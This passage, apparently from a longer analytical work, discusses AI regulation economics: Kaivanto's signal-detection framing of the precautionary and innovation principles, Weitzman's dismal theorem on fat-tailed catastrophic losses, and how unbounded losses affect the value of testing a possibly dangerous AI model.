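Campaigners for stricter AI rules often invoke the precautionary principle. Their opponents increasingly respond with an innovation principle, which a European industry group began to promote in 2013. Under this principle, EU institutions should assess and address how new rules affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible but the strong forms conflict.

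The strongest version of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Under a matching version of the innovation principle, speculative worries should never hold back concrete benefits. Both treat one kind of mistake as infinitely bad, so no evidence about the other kind can change the decision. The weak versions treat all costs as finite, so people can trade them off.

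Kaivanto's model for doing so comes from signal detection theory, a way of setting the point at which a noisy signal should count as an alarm. Studies of a technology produce a score. Scores for harmful technologies are higher on average than scores for safe ones, by d′ standard deviations, so d′ measures how well the current science can tell the two apart. The regulator intervenes if the score passes a cutoff. Under bell-shaped errors, the best cutoff is:

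$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left[\frac{(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}}{p\,C_{\text{miss}}}\right]$$

The C terms are the costs of each mistake, 10 and 200 in the base example. A d′ of about 2.1 matches the accuracy of the 80% test. At a 4% prior, such a test with the best cutoff detects 84% of dangerous models and flags 13% of safe ones. Using this cutoff raises the test's value only from 5.44 to 5.48.

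With weaker evidence or more lopsided costs, the cutoff moves so far in one direction that hardly any score could change the decision. The regulator should then stop waiting for studies. Kaivanto calls this a red light if the answer is to intervene and a green light if it is to permit, and treats them as the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles. Between them is an amber zone, where the regulator should wait and monitor. The table applies this framework to the costs of the base example, with the 0.4% tolerance from Kaivanto's illustration. At that tolerance, a red light means that at most 0.4% of safe technologies would score low enough to escape intervention, and a green light means that at most 0.4% of harmful technologies would score high enough to be stopped.

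| How well science separates safe from harmful (d′) | Green light below | Red light above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 54% |
| 2.1 (as accurate as the 80% test) | 0.002% | 99% |

Good evidence widens the amber zone, so people with a wider range of priors have a reason to wait for the result. The range in the last row is much wider than the 0.6% to 18% found earlier, because here the regulator can adjust the cutoff to suit the prior. The evidence is also free in this model, and it would be worth very little near the edges of the zone.

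The first row shows what happens when the public no longer trusts the science. People whose estimate is below 4.8% want the technology permitted now, and those whose estimate is above it want a ban. Kaivanto suggests that loss of trust can polarise society in this way even when nobody holds absolute values. Outsiders may assign a d′ close to zero to an AI test that only its developer has seen, however accurate the test is.

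The framework also requires the regulator to name a specific measure before asking whether precaution justifies it, because the cost of a false alarm depends on the measure. The same evidence can justify a two-month delay but not a permanent ban. Any measure that gets a red light must then pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If studies will improve, the cost of wrongly permitting a harmful technology should include the option value of deciding later with a higher d′.

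Kaivanto uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes. Limiting a trial's size and length limits the loss from a miss, which keeps the decision in the amber zone while the regulator learns. This argument applies to specific products, but general-purpose AI models can be used in an open-ended set of ways, by careless and malicious people as well as sensible ones, so nobody can list the losses that the formula requires. Kaivanto concludes that bringing these AI models into sandboxes would need a different justification.

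That conclusion is also a problem for the base example, which reduces every possible harm to a single loss of 200. It is less of a problem for checks on one named danger, such as help with a pathogen, because a regulator can at least describe the harm. Even for these checks, Kaivanto expects interest groups to contest every input.

### Losses without a known limit

All of these methods multiply a probability by a loss. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this product has no stable value for some catastrophes. His list of perhaps half a dozen dangers comparable to climate change includes "runaway computer systems".

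The argument depends on the distribution of losses having a fat tail, which means that the probability of ever larger losses falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman supposes that people don't know how widely future outcomes can vary and have to estimate the spread from past observations. Extreme outcomes may be very rare for any one value of the spread, but averaging over all the values that the observations leave possible makes them much more likely and produces a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains fat after any finite number of them.

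An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer a disaster leaves them. In Weitzman's model, its value rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability falls only as a power of that scale, so the product of the two grows without limit. In the model, society today should therefore be willing to give up an unlimited amount for one more guaranteed unit in the future, a result Weitzman calls the dismal theorem.

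Nobody can pay an infinite price, so he sets a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end, which he treats as a much larger version of the value economists put on a human life. If relative risk aversion is 2, his equations imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a risk q is qΛ/(1 + qΛ), where Λ is that value as a multiple of consumption per person. For a risk of 0.5%, the shares are as follows.

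| Value placed on survival (Λ) | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The middle row is Weitzman's example. A value of 100 roughly matches estimates for one human life, and he thinks even this is accurate only to within a factor of ten. The figure for a whole civilisation is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much. Capping the loss removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap.

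#### Replies to the theorem

The climate economist Nordhaus points out that the result holds only when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. Weitzman's formal condition on risk aversion is weaker than this suggests, since he requires only that relative risk aversion stay above some positive level however poor people become. The theorem still doesn't apply to the base example, where the loss is fixed and the developer is risk-neutral. But the fixed loss of 200 is an assumption, and the theorem covers cases where nobody can defend such an assumption.

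A second objection is that the argument, taken too literally, would forbid almost everything, because many technologies have some conceivable path to disaster. Weitzman considers this objection and answers that each case should be judged by how much is known that could thin the tail. Astronomers know asteroid orbits and the rate of past collisions, so they can estimate the probability of a large impact well. Countless combinations of genes have already undergone natural selection, which is a reason to doubt that a genetically modified crop will overrun wild species. He finds no comparable reassurance for the climate. By the same test, frontier AI looks more like the climate than like asteroids, since there is no record of comparable systems and no accepted argument that sets a ceiling on the harm.

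People can also learn and change course, which Weitzman's two-period model leaves out. He accepts that this matters, but notes that greenhouse gases keep warming the planet for centuries after a society learns of the danger, and that early spending on clean technology may also be irreversible. An AI company that hosts its model can correct a mistake far sooner, provided the harm starts small.

Weitzman also thinks that, given the theorem, ambiguity aversion may be an unnecessary addition to the theory. If potential losses are open-ended, people who maximize ordinary expected utility already fear a poorly understood catastrophe more than one with known odds.

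#### What a very large loss does to the value of a test

In the base example, information about the loss becomes less valuable as the loss grows without bound. The table keeps the prior at 4% and raises the loss.

| Loss from a dangerous model | Best choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | release | 4.0 | 2.24 |
| 240 | either | 9.6 | 6.72 |
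| 1,000 | withhold | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | withhold | 9.6 | 0 |

Once the possible loss is large enough, the developer would withhold the model without a test, so testing is useful only for recovering the benefit of releasing a safe model. That benefit is at most 9.6 on average, however large the loss. As the loss grows, an imperfect test eventually becomes worthless, because the risk that remains after a clean result is too great to release the model. If the loss is unlimited, only a test that never misses danger could justify release.

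This result assumes that withholding the model is safe. Weitzman raises the same problem for climate change when he asks how to compare its fat tail with those of proposed solutions such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Suppose that a world without the new model faces a 1% chance of an equally large disaster, perhaps a pandemic, which a safe model would prevent. A model that passes the 80% test still has a 0.92% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it is slightly safer than withholding it. The test is then worth 15.8 if the loss is 10,000 and 80.6 if it is 100,000, and its value keeps rising with the loss. If the chance of the outside disaster were 0.5% instead, releasing a model that had passed would be riskier than withholding it, and at these losses the test would again be worth nothing.

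With losses this large, the answer can therefore depend on a difference of a fraction of a percentage point between two probabilities that nobody can measure. Reducing the possible loss is more dependable than estimating it. If the loss is 10,000 and withholding is safe, the 80% test adds no value to the original decision. If isolation, restricted access or quick withdrawal reliably kept the loss to 100, release would be worth 5.6 and the test would add another 2.24.
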